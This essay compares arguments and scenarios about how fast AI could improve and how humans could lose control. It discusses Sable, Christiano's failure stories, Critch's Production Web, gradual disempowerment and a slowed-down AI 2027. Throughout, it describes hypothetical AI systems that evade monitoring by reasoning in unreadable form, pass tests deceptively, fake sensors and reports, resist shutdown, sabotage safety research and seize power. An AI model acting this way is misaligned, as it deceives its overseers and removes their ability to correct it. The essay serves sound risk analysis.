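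Collier reads this as a story about a discontinuity, because Sable acquires overnight both the desire and the ability to escape, and can then take over the world in months. A commenter on her reply disagreed. The book mentions that AI models had been caught thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024, so Sable's thoughts aren't new. Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, but Galvanic's engineers gave it that ability. The commenter compared Sable's improvements to those between two real generations of AI models. Sable is the first to make a successful plan because it is more capable, and in any gradual story some system has to be the first to succeed.

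Collier then asked why lessons from earlier models wouldn't help to contain Sable if it is only a stronger version of them. The book's answer is that safety measures can fail when an AI starts to think in a new way. Its real-world example is chatbots that companies trained in late 2022, mostly in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get around that training by asking in Portuguese. In the story, Sable similarly starts thinking in something like a new language, which Galvanic's monitoring tools can't follow.

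Another commenter in the same discussion conceded that this is a sudden jump in ability that also disables the monitoring, but argued that the monitoring could fail without the jump. An update might make Sable's reasoning harder to read without making Sable more capable, or Sable might behave well during a test of looser restrictions so that Galvanic leaves them loose. He also imagined an AI that develops a sense of sarcasm while its monitor can't recognise it. The monitor would still read every sentence but miss that some now mean the opposite of their literal meaning.

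Collier is right that the book's story contains a fairly sudden change, but these examples show that its conclusion doesn't need a sudden change in ability. The conclusion does need the safety measures to fail before anyone notices. The Portuguese example supports this only partly, since users found that weakness, reported it and survived. It shows that safety training can fail in a situation that developers didn't train for, but not that developers will overlook every such failure in a more dangerous system.

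### The first critical attempt

Harms' main reply to Collier doesn't depend on the story. He argues that people will at some point build the first AI capable of taking over the world, and that if it is misaligned, they won't get to try again. He compares this to discovering an asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. People would have learned a lot of relevant things from earlier spaceflight, but a miss would still kill everyone.

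This is true however slowly AI improves, but it is also true of anything that can fail fatally, including many things that usually go well. The first flight of a new airliner is also a first critical attempt for the test pilots, and they nearly always survive, because wind tunnels, simulators and ground tests have already exposed most of the dangerous faults. The book argues that alignment is more like sending a probe to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Having only one attempt therefore doesn't tell us how likely it is to fail, which depends on how much of what people learn from weaker AI still holds for the first AI that could win.

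Kraus asks why there should be a clean break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones that could take over. He suspects the argument relies on the assumption that intelligence rises sharply at some threshold, as it did between chimpanzees and humans. He thinks that without such a rise, developers could keep using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

However, an AI's behavior can change suddenly without a sharp rise in its intelligence. Suppose that a misaligned AI will try to take control only if its chance of success is above 90%. Over ten years, developers release six versions, whose chances of success are 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. The first five versions behave perfectly and the sixth attempts a takeover. Five aligned versions would have behaved just as well, so the early results couldn't have helped the developers tell whether the AI was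 aligned.

The example makes some strong assumptions. The AI has to judge its own chances accurately, since a version that has a 20% chance of success but believes it has a 95% chance will try too early and expose itself. It also has to recognise fake opportunities. Developers can set a trap, such as a seemingly unguarded way out of its data centre, and watch whether it tries to escape. They can also study its internal reasoning. A slow takeoff gives them more versions to trap and more time to study each one. But if developers train away every attempt they catch, they may be left with an AI that has only become better at spotting traps.

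Harms thinks a long, slow period of exposure to weaker AI would help, and he supports policies to slow AI down. He objects to calling this period "more than one shot", because developers would be learning from failures at an easier task. He guesses that Yudkowsky sees current safety work as relevant but insufficient, and thinks people would fail even with ten years of smooth progress, because the problem is very hard and they can't learn from many of the failures that matter most.

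The philosopher William MacAskill questioned this last step. He had argued in his comments on the book that developers can test AI models in a wide variety of environments. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, replied that existing work is insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill then asked how anyone can be so confident that it will be insufficient, when future researchers may have help from human-level AI and may gain time by restricting misaligned systems or striking deals with them. He isn't assuming a slow takeoff. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one year, and he calls managing that acceleration the key challenge.

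Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI can help enough with alignment. They accept that it could help people understand what happens inside AI systems, but they say that people could see a problem and still be unable to fix it. They also think that an AI capable of solving alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans couldn't tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones. These are serious difficulties for a plan that hands the whole problem to AI, but less so for using AI on smaller tasks that people can check, such as finding inputs that make another system misbehave. Kraus finds it hard to rule out that AI systems will be capable enough to produce useful ideas and still safe enough to use.

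Collier also questions whether failure with the first superintelligence has to be fatal. She expects a wide range of AI systems that are better than human experts but still can't take over the world alone. Biologists have told her that the weapons in stories like Sable's would require many slow laboratory experiments, which intelligence can't simply replace. If she is right, people could survive a failed takeover attempt by a superhuman AI and learn from it. She was answering the claim in Harms' essay that a failed attempt might give people useful information but no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. That lack of experience matters less the closer the attempt comes to succeeding. In the example of the six versions, the version with an 80% chance of success would be very similar to the one with a 95% chance. If the 80% version tried and failed, developers would learn a great deal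 about its successor.

The level of ability at which failure becomes fatal can also change. An AI that could take over a world with careless laboratories and poorly protected data centres might fail in one with good security. A slow takeoff gives people time to improve their defences, which would raise the level of ability an AI needs to take over. It also gives them time to put AI in charge of more laboratories, data centres and weapons, which would lower that level.

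## How control could be lost without a fast takeoff

Several researchers have described how people could lose control by putting AI in charge of more and more over several years, without any sudden jump in what AI can do. In a survey published in 2021, experts gave two of these gradual scenarios, both by Christiano, about twice as much combined weight as the classic fast takeover scenario.

### Optimising what can be measured

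In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that AI will get much better at reaching goals that people can measure than at reaching goals they can't. For example, a police force can count reported crimes but can't easily count the crimes it prevented. An AI system can try thousands of ways to reduce reported crime and keep whatever works, because every attempt gets a clear score. It can't learn to prevent crime this way if nobody can score the attempts.

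The problem develops gradually. Companies and governments give AI systems measurable goals, the results are good at first, and people hand over more work. Then the systems find ways to improve the measurements without improving anything else. An AI police system might suppress complaints and hide its own failures, so that citizens feel safe when they aren't. Investors who want to use their profits to change the world end up with AI advisers that only convince them they are succeeding. For a while, people notice these tricks, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. But the world eventually becomes too complicated for people to make these corrections themselves, so they hand that job to AI systems that also pursue measurable goals.

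Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and experts could reasonably argue that the AI systems were serving the public no worse than corrupt officials or company shareholders would. A country that tried to stop would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Humans might survive, but their wishes would have little effect on the future.

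In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), people try much harder to prevent this. ("Outer" means that the fault lies in the goal developers train for, which the AI learns correctly.) AI systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons, and some early accidents happen. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. An AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city because they can fake the messages coming out of it.

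Developers fix each of these problems. They penalise fraud even if it comes to light years later, audit the auditors, and install more cameras. The fixes work, but they also train AI systems to make sure that no problem ever appears in a report. That is nearly the same as preventing problems while people still understand what the cameras should show, but not once AI systems have designed the cameras, the factories and the regulations. By then, people can tell whether a factory makes household goods or weapons only by asking another AI system. Eventually the AI systems keep the reports perfect by seizing or faking the sensors and killing or locking out anyone who might interfere.

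The AI systems in the story constantly compete in ordinary ways, as the marketing systems of two rival burger chains would. One commenter therefore asked why no security AI would expose the plan in return for a reward. Christiano answered that the plan would have to look acceptable to people even after someone had pointed out all its risks, perhaps because it relies on machinery that no human understands. He counts this among the ways the story is more pessimistic than what he expects to happen.

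The story covers about three years, from a slightly strange world to the end of human control. Christiano guessed it would really take between 3 and 30 years. He thought the story would be much scarier in a much faster takeoff and significantly less scary in a much slower one, because people would have more time to solve the problem. Three years is close to the border between fast and slow, so the story is weaker support for the claim that people would lose control in a twenty-year takeoff.

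### Influence-seeking systems and a cascade of failures

The second half of *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that learn to seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever behavior scores well, and an influence-seeking system will score well because doing what its developers want gets it deployed and trusted. Stricter tests may not help, since such a system would try to pass those too.

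Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, but he finds it very plausible that this would happen by default. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while only a narrow range would match what its developers intended. On the other hand, developers train systems through many small changes, so a system might already be doing roughly what they want before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence.

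These systems behave well at first because people could still replace them. Occasionally one fails, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a law enforcement system starts defending itself against being switched off. People deal with each case and keep automating. Then a few automated systems fail during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Their failures make the crisis worse, which puts other systems in situations their training did not cover, and some of those fail too.

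At this point people can no longer recover from a large failure of automation, so they can't punish systems that misbehave. An influence-seeking system now gains more by securing its position after the collapse than by continuing to please its operators. For example, an AI that manages a country's fuel supply normally delivers fuel wherever the government asks, because otherwise engineers would replace it. During a collapse that has scattered the engineers and cut their communications, it can send the fuel to the power stations that keep its own data centres running. When the crisis ends, people can't remove the systems that survived it.

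Christiano also describes a quieter version in which generals give an order one day and the automated army ignores it. In both versions, people discover within days that they have lost control, though AI may have improved gradually for many years. The AI systems only need to be able to defeat humanity when it is weakest and already depends on them.

The cascade needs many systems to turn against people at about the same time, which is most likely if copies of a few AI models run most automated systems.

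Christiano thinks these problems are worse when progress is fast, but he would still be scared if takeoff lasted several years. In a fast enough takeoff, he expects much the same problems to arise inside one AI company instead of across the world.

### Competition between automated companies

In Christiano's stories, misaligned goals and competition both contribute to the loss of control. The AI researcher Andrew Critch mainly blames competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his main slow story, the Production Web, companies begin using AI software that can manage staff and negotiate deals. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies start to trade mostly with one another, and within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

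The companies sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can show a court that consumers have been harmed. They pay each other in digital currencies that human auditors can't follow. Even their own directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people can't live without the companies or get past their defences. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

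Critch tells this story in several versions, which all end the same way. In one, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules until the stricter countries give in. He calls competitive pressure a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it tends to produce the same result whoever carries out each step. A simple example of such a process is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. One can stop to look in a shop window and another can take over the lead, but the group still gets there.

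Critch chose the versions, so their shared ending doesn't show that the ending is hard to avoid. He could have written one in which the largest economies agree on common rules and close their markets to companies that break them. He doesn't claim such an agreement is impossible. He notes that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, and he suggests reducing the pressure to produce and designing more cooperative ways for companies to interact.

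A commenter argued that a company that faithfully served its shareholders would automate just as much as other companies and be about as efficient, and asked at what point it would harm those shareholders. Critch answered that companies that aim only to acquire resources tend to outcompete those that spend some of their resources on things people value.

That tendency may be weaker than it sounds. If two equally large companies each earn 30% a year on their capital, and one reinvests all its profits while the other pays a fifth of its profits to human owners, the first grows by 30% a year and the second by 24%. After thirty years, the first is about four times as large, but the second still has about a fifth of their combined capital. Its owners would lose much of their influence, but not all of it. For people to lose everything, the larger company would also have to drive the smaller one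 out of business, or use up something they both need, such as breathable air. Critch's story includes that last step, which governments would have the strongest reasons to prevent.

He also tells a fast version, the Flash Economy. On day 1 a company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to build organisations that run themselves. There are dozens by day 60. By day 90 many of them can predict human institutions, including the stock market, extremely well, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. Within six months they are building well-defended facilities. By the end of the first year, robots are putting up 100,000 free houses a day, and in the second year factories that build more factories start to cover the Earth. The story ends the same way as the Production Web.

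Governments fail in both versions, but their failure is much easier to explain in the fast one. There, the new organisations only need to keep governments from acting for about a year, and most people are delighted with the organisations during that time. In the Production Web, governments do nothing effective for years while evidence of danger accumulates, so the pressure on them not to act has to be far stronger. Critch believes competition can lead to disaster at either speed, but he also points out that a slow war gives people more opportunities to make peace than a fast one, and so might be less likely to end in extinction.

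### One project that pulls ahead

The scenarios so far involve many AI systems spread through the economy, but Kokotajlo argued that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in the slow takeoff Christiano describes, where progress is 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. He reasoned that a technological lead of 30 years was enough to conquer the rest of the world in the industrial era, when the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough, and technology companies sometimes have leads that long.

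He later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). A lead measured in time shrinks automatically when everyone speeds up. If the leading project has 300 secret ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival discovers 100 ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If both become ten times faster, the rival will discover 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas will put it less than four months behind. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas. It will struggle to collect that many if most of its progress comes from published discoveries, which help its rivals just as much.

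If many companies share in a slow takeoff, this is a good reason to doubt that a single project would dominate. It is a weaker reason if the acceleration comes mainly from AI systems that the leader keeps to itself. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company with 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also thinks that a company controlled by its own AI systems could take over a government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, without having to fight it. But the scenario he found most plausible by then was the second half of *What failure looks like*. He reads its cascade of failures as a coup, in which powerful AI systems decide it is time to act together.

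### Losing control when no AI seizes it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control permanently even if no AI system tries to take it. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it could fund itself by taxing AI companies, it would have less reason to do so.

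Companies would be the first to replace people. A company that insists on close human oversight makes slower and eventually worse decisions than its competitors, and investors move their money elsewhere. Regulation could strengthen the incentive to replace people, because employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. Expectations also strengthen it. A student who expects AI to do most accounting within ten years won't spend five years training as an accountant, and the resulting shortage gives firms another reason to use AI.

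People might try to correct this through politics, for example by taxing automated companies and sharing out the money. But those companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. And if states no longer needed workers or soldiers, a general strike or mutiny wouldn't threaten them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough to make each AI system do what its developers want, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome.

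Disempowerment could be mild or severe. In the milder form, people may be richer than today but have almost no say in what the economy produces. In the severe form, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models only the severe form, as a path from widespread AI use to unemployment and then to poverty, and it recommends making sure that people can still meet their needs. A generous universal income would do that, but it wouldn't prevent the milder form, because people would depend on whoever controlled the payments and would have little to bargain with if the payments stopped.

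Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People respond to what they believe about a technology, sometimes long before it affects them. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, if enough people believe AI will make them powerless, they may organise against it while they still have power. Jedlička therefore considers a steady loss of control without serious conflict unlikely.

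Jedlička is right that people would probably resist a gradual handover of control, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. If dockworkers in one country keep AI out of its ports, for example, ships may start using the cheaper ports next door. Whether resistance succeeds depends on how widely people can coordinate it. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major conflict before it arrives. Such a conflict might halt the handover, or it might be the crisis that sets off Christiano's cascade.

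### What slow stories assume instead of speed

Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven takeover scenarios in 2021, including all the ones above except gradual disempowerment. In the fast scenarios people don't have time to respond, while in the slow ones they keep using misaligned systems for years, often after seeing some of them go wrong. Clarke and Martin found that instead of assuming speed, the slow scenarios assume that competitive pressure is strong enough to keep deployment going for years, that governments and companies repeatedly make poor decisions, and that case-by-case fixes work well enough to reassure people but not to solve the problem.

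In slow-takeoff scenarios, however, the AI has to do less, because people give it power and it doesn't have to seize power from a weak starting position. The table largely follows Clarke and Martin's comparison, with a row added for gradual disempowerment.

| Story | Speed | AI systems | Competitive pressure | Decisions that must go wrong | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
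| Classic fast takeover | Days to months | One | Matters little after release | Building the system, and perhaps releasing it | Defeat everyone from a start with almost no resources |
| Flash Economy | Months | Many | Strong, but only for a short time | Sharing the key software freely | Build and defend its own infrastructure quickly |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Years | Many | Strong | Automating widely, responding weakly to warning signs | Only the work that people give it |
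| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Years, then a sudden collapse | Many | Very strong, as accidents have already done damage | Automating widely, carrying on through worsening accidents | Exploit a crisis |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | About three years | Many | Fairly strong | Automating widely, patching accidents one at a time | Corrupt the sensors and overpower people, using factories and drones it already runs |
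| Production Web | Years | Many | Very strong | Automating widely, failing to regulate despite obvious danger | Defend factories it already runs |
| Slow takeoff with one dominant project | Years | One ahead of many | A race for economic or military dominance | Letting one project gather most of the research | Defeat humans and rival AI systems, starting with large resources |
| Gradual disempowerment | Gradual, with no fixed length | Many | Strong in business, politics and culture | Replacing people in nearly every role | Only the work that people give it |

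What an AI is good at matters as well as how capable it is. An AI that starts with no resources has to gain control of other people's computers, money and machines, so it needs to be extremely good at hacking or persuasion. An AI that already runs factories and drones may only need to use them well enough to win a fight. Clarke and Martin also imagined a system that is no cleverer overall than its rivals but is very good at one thing, such as manipulating people or hacking.

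Nobody knows how large an advantage a takeover would require. An AI system that controlled half of the world's output could presumably win by force, so that is a rough upper limit. The lower limit could be tiny. Hitler controlled almost none of the world's resources in 1920, yet twenty years later he ruled much of Europe, largely because he persuaded people to hand him existing institutions. His rise is therefore a closer precedent for loss of control in a slow takeoff than for an AI that breaks out of a laboratory.

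To dismiss the risk at every speed, a sceptic therefore has to hold two views. Doubting that an AI could conquer the world from inside a data centre is a good objection to the classic fast takeover, but hardly any objection to gradual disempowerment. Trusting governments and companies to act sensibly over many years is a reason to doubt the slow scenarios, but it is less reassuring about a takeover that lasts a week.

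### Whether the mistakes would come together

Countries have made both good and bad decisions about dangerous technology. None has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several have fought wars in which one might have brought a short-term advantage. But countries burned more and more fossil fuel for decades after scientists produced plausible evidence of climate change in the 1960s. A nuclear attack invites immediate retaliation against whoever launches it, whereas burning coal brings immediate profit, and the damage comes later and falls on everyone.

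The first half of *What failure looks like* resembles the climate case, because AI makes people richer for years before they notice what they have lost. The second half resembles it less, because if AI systems had already seized money or attacked people, deploying more of them would look reckless even to the companies that would profit.

A scenario that requires many bad decisions may seem improbable for that reason alone. Suppose humans lose control only if they make five bad decisions, such as automating the army, weakening the AI regulator and ignoring the first serious accident. If they have a 42% chance of making each one, independently of the others, the chance that they make all five is 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%.

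The decisions may share a cause, however. Let there be a 40% chance of an intense race between two countries. In a race each decision goes wrong with 90% probability, and without one it goes wrong with 10% probability. Each decision still has a 42% chance of going wrong overall, because 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. But the chance that all five go wrong is now

0.4 × 0.9⁵ + 0.6 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 23.6%,

which is about eighteen times higher. Counting the mistakes in a slow story therefore tells us little about its probability unless we also know whether one cause could produce them all. A race is a plausible candidate, since it would affect the army, the regulator and the companies at the same time.

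Safety may also depend on many companies each making a good decision. If ten companies could each release a dangerous system, and each has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is about 35%. Critch's argument about competition is strongest in cases like this, where one company's caution can't prevent the harm.

But this scenario requires the race to continue throughout the takeoff. If there is a 10% chance each year that the rivals reach an agreement to end it, the race has an 81% chance of lasting two years but only a 21% chance of lasting fifteen. This is an advantage of a slow takeoff, though it would be smaller if agreement became harder every year because countries that had already automated their armies and power grids had more to lose by turning back.

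### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect institutions to adopt AI much more cautiously than the slow stories assume. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. In slides based on the essay and with the same title, Narayanan gives the large language model as an example of an invention and the AI code editor as an example of a product, and stresses that there is a big gap between the two.

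According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, adoption lags decades behind technical ability in areas where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and regulators limit its speed. Even if an AI system could diagnose heart disease better than any cardiologist in 2028, hospitals would still have to test it on their own patients, decide who is liable for its errors and retrain their staff before they could rely on it. High scores on exams and other tests measure progress in methods, so they are little help in predicting when hospitals will rely on such a system. An Aalborg University course on AI governance summarises the paper's conclusion as the view that existing institutions are enough to keep humans in control.

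If this is correct, P(L | slow) is very small. A society that takes forty years to put AI into its hospitals and power stations can correct many mistakes and keep people who know how to do the work. Scenarios in which control is lost slowly assume, in place of speed, that competition will force organisations to hand over control even when doing so is dangerous. The argument also challenges that assumption.

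Slow adoption may only postpone the loss of control, since a country can become dependent on AI over forty years as well as over ten. Kulveit and colleagues also think institutions protect people partly because they need them, so they doubt that this protection will last. They reject the comparison with earlier technologies because the calculator took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate, whereas AI may eventually do both. Regulation could even speed up adoption if it makes human workers expensive but does not restrict AI. This argument is least convincing in medicine and aviation, where regulators already control which machines people may use.

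Adoption can also be fast in the places that matter most for a takeover. AI companies can let AI systems do more of their research without waiting for hospitals or other slower industries to adopt them, so a misaligned system could gain control inside an AI company while the rest of the economy was still testing AI.

Much also depends on how capable AI becomes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with advanced AI but without superintelligence, an idea the essay's outline calls "incoherent as usually conceptualized". A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the changes superintelligent AI may bring are too large for the comparison with normal technology to hold. If AI systems could out-argue every regulator and design products that no competitor could match, the old limits on adoption might not last. The reply also suggests that the original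 essay is popular because people would like it to be true, which may be so but has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They write that their worldview seems almost tautological to people who hold it, and that belief in superintelligence seems just as obvious to its supporters. Many people had become interested in their original essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, and they warn that these readers may have misunderstood the thesis, which doesn't depend on any one model being weak. By the same reasoning, one impressive model wouldn't refute it. The argument also relies on adoption taking decades, and this prediction is easier to test. It will have failed if armies or hospitals let AI systems make irreversible decisions without a human check within a few years of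 those systems becoming available.

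## Rewriting AI 2027 for a slower takeoff

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fast takeoff could end in human extinction. Because the scenario has definite steps and dates, we can slow it down and check which steps still work, and many do. Apart from an early theft, the steps that depend most on speed all happen between September and November 2027, when people see signs of misalignment, decide to continue anyway and let the AI design its own successor.

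### The story at its original speed

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2, by copying small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries race harder.

In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this milestone the superhuman coder, which is slightly more demanding than the automated coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but its algorithms improve only four times faster than they would without AI, partly because experiments still need time and chips. By September a better model, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

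Agent-4 is misaligned, because OpenBrain mostly rewarded it for succeeding at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only in a few areas. The safety team finds two worrying signs. Copies of Agent-4 do better at some alignment research when the team adds random noise to them, as if the noise disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but such probes give false alarms. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. DeepCent is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

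Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, while OpenBrain believes it is getting a model that follows the company's rules. By December Agent-5 is superintelligent, and senior officials are starting to rely on its advice. In 2028 the United States and China let their AI systems run special industrial zones, where robots build factories that make more robots. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace both systems with a single jointly designed one, but the old systems are misaligned and design it to serve themselves. In mid-2030 the new system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

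AI 2027 has a fast takeoff, with only nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, but its AI seizes power slowly. The killing starts about two and a half years after the point of no return in late 2027, though Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors had no strong view about the length of this delay. An AI that nobody is likely to challenge has little to lose by waiting, and it can use the time to build the factories it needs to survive without people.

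Agent-5 doesn't need extraordinary powers of persuasion either. *AI 2027* says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, so the last part of the plot needs little rewriting for a slower takeoff.

### A later start or a longer takeoff

Someone who finds the story too fast may mean that 2027 is too early or that nine months is too short. These objections call for different rewrites.

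If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2033 and superintelligence followed that December, China might already make its own advanced chips, robots might be common, and alignment researchers would have had six more years to work. But once the takeoff began, the committee would still have about a month to decide what to do about Agent-4. A longer takeoff would give the committee more time, even if the superhuman coder still arrived in 2027.

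Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the progress they describe over the course of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster, taking from about ten weeks to five years. A five-year version is therefore at the edge of what they considered plausible, and a ten-year version is beyond it.

A later superhuman coder may also mean a slower takeoff. Lifland expects this because both depend on how much AI improves for a given amount of computing power and research. If coding isn't automated until 2033, each improvement will probably have required more computing power and research than he assumed, and later improvements probably will too.

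Either change is a lot of work for the writer. Lifland said the team rarely moved the events to 2028 or 2029, or made the takeoff twice as fast or slow, because they would have had to rework too much of the story. (The interview appeared in August 2026, but he evidently recorded it months earlier, before his group had finished its next scenario.) The team also kept OpenBrain well ahead of its American rivals even after they began to expect a closer race, because changing this would have affected every later event. OpenBrain's lead is therefore partly left over from an early draft, and readers shouldn't treat it as a careful forecast.

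### What a three-month lead is worth

OpenBrain's nearest American rivals are about three months behind it. Three months is 25% of the time from automated coding to superintelligence in a one-year takeoff, and 2.5% in a ten-year takeoff. The table also shows how many American presidential elections would fall within the takeoff, and how many of a company's original researchers would still work there if 10% left each year.

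| Length of takeoff | Three-month lead as a share of it | Presidential elections | Original researchers who remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 0 or 1 | 90% |
| Two years | 12.5% | 0 or 1 | 81% |
| Five years | 5% | 1 or 2 | 59% |
| Ten years | 2.5% | 2 or 3 | 35% |

At the original speed, these other people have little time to affect the outcome. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove, but they don't elect a president before Agent-5 becomes superintelligent. In a ten-year takeoff, they would elect one at least twice. About two-thirds of the researchers who knew OpenBrain's secrets at the start would have left, and some would have taken those secrets to rivals or told regulators what they had seen. More time doesn't guarantee that any of these people would make things safer. Voters might elect a president who promises to beat China, and a departing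 researcher might help a careless company catch up.

A longer takeoff also makes it easier to recover from a pause. Suppose OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent and stops for five months while DeepCent continues. OpenBrain ends up three months behind. In a one-year takeoff, that is a quarter of the way to superintelligence, and OpenBrain may never catch up. In a ten-year takeoff, it is only a fortieth, which OpenBrain might regain with a better chip or a few good ideas. The members who voted to keep using Agent-4 would have a much weaker argument in the slower takeoff.

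These percentages assume steady progress, but a long takeoff may be slow for years and very fast at the end. If the rate of progress doubles every year for ten years, the last three months account for about 16% of the total progress, while the first three account for less than 0.02%. A three-month lead that meant almost nothing at the start would therefore matter a great deal by the end. If the committee votes only in the final year, it could face nearly the same choice as in the original story.

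Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote an ending in which the committee votes to slow down and OpenBrain uses the few months available to switch to a safer kind of AI. *AI 2027* notes that this ending was harder to write than the bad one because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting position. Lifland says they tried for a while to write a version that ended well even if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment, but they couldn't find political events that seemed realistic. Their difficulty is some evidence that speed matters. If alignment takes two years of work, OpenBrain and every rival would have to stop for longer than the original takeoff lasted. In a ten-year takeoff, researchers could do two years of work without anyone stopping, as long as what they learned still applied to later models.

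### Which steps survive

Suppose slow experiments lengthen every stage of the takeoff equally, from the theft to superintelligence. The verdicts below are rough judgments about whether each step would still be likely for its original reason.

| Step in the story | Two years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theft brings the rival close | Survives | Weakens | Needs a new cause |
| Training produces a misaligned AI | Survives | Survives | Weakens |
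| The signs of misalignment stay inconclusive | Survives | Weakens | Needs a new cause |
| The committee votes to continue | Survives | Weakens | Needs a new cause |
| The AI secretly aligns its successor to itself | Survives | Weakens | Needs a new cause |
| People hand over decisions | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Robots and factories multiply | Survives | Survives | Survives, perhaps before superintelligence |
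| The AI seizes power | Survives | Survives | Weakens |

The two-year version is close to the original. The committee might have two or three months to decide instead of one, and its members could still reasonably fear that a pause would lose the race.

The theft matters less in a longer takeoff because the stolen model goes out of date. Both companies would train many more models before anyone reached superintelligence. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and closing that gap saves it six months, which is half of a one-year takeoff but only a twentieth of a ten-year one. For the race to be close at the time of the vote, China would have to keep stealing models or gain an advantage of its own, such as cheaper chips.

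Misalignment depends much less on speed. Developers who reward the wrong behavior will get a misaligned AI whether training takes a month or a year. In a ten-year takeoff they have more chances to discover this and change their methods, but they may keep making decisions that hide the problem. In AI 2027, for example, OpenBrain lets Agent-3 think in long lists of numbers instead of English because this improves its performance. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if AI systems still reasoned mostly in faithful English, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be more optimistic. A company could give up readable reasoning at any takeoff speed if its rivals were doing the same.

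The signs of misalignment would probably not stay so ambiguous for ten years. If the month between the memo and the vote grew in proportion, researchers would have more than a year. They could repeat the noise test on other models, check how often the probes give false alarms, and train some systems to sabotage research to see whether the results look similar. The evidence would remain inconclusive only if Agent-4 could hide well enough to defeat tests that people invent during that time.

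The committee would also have to vote more than once. If it reviewed its newest model every year and had an independent 80% chance of continuing each time, it would have a 33% chance of continuing five times in a row and an 11% chance of continuing ten times. But the votes wouldn't be independent. In the original story, Agent-5 easily wins more trust partly because the committee has already decided that things are probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. Several harmless years could have the same effect. The competitive pressure in Christiano's and Critch's slow stories could also keep a committee voting to continue, even without the fear of losing within months.

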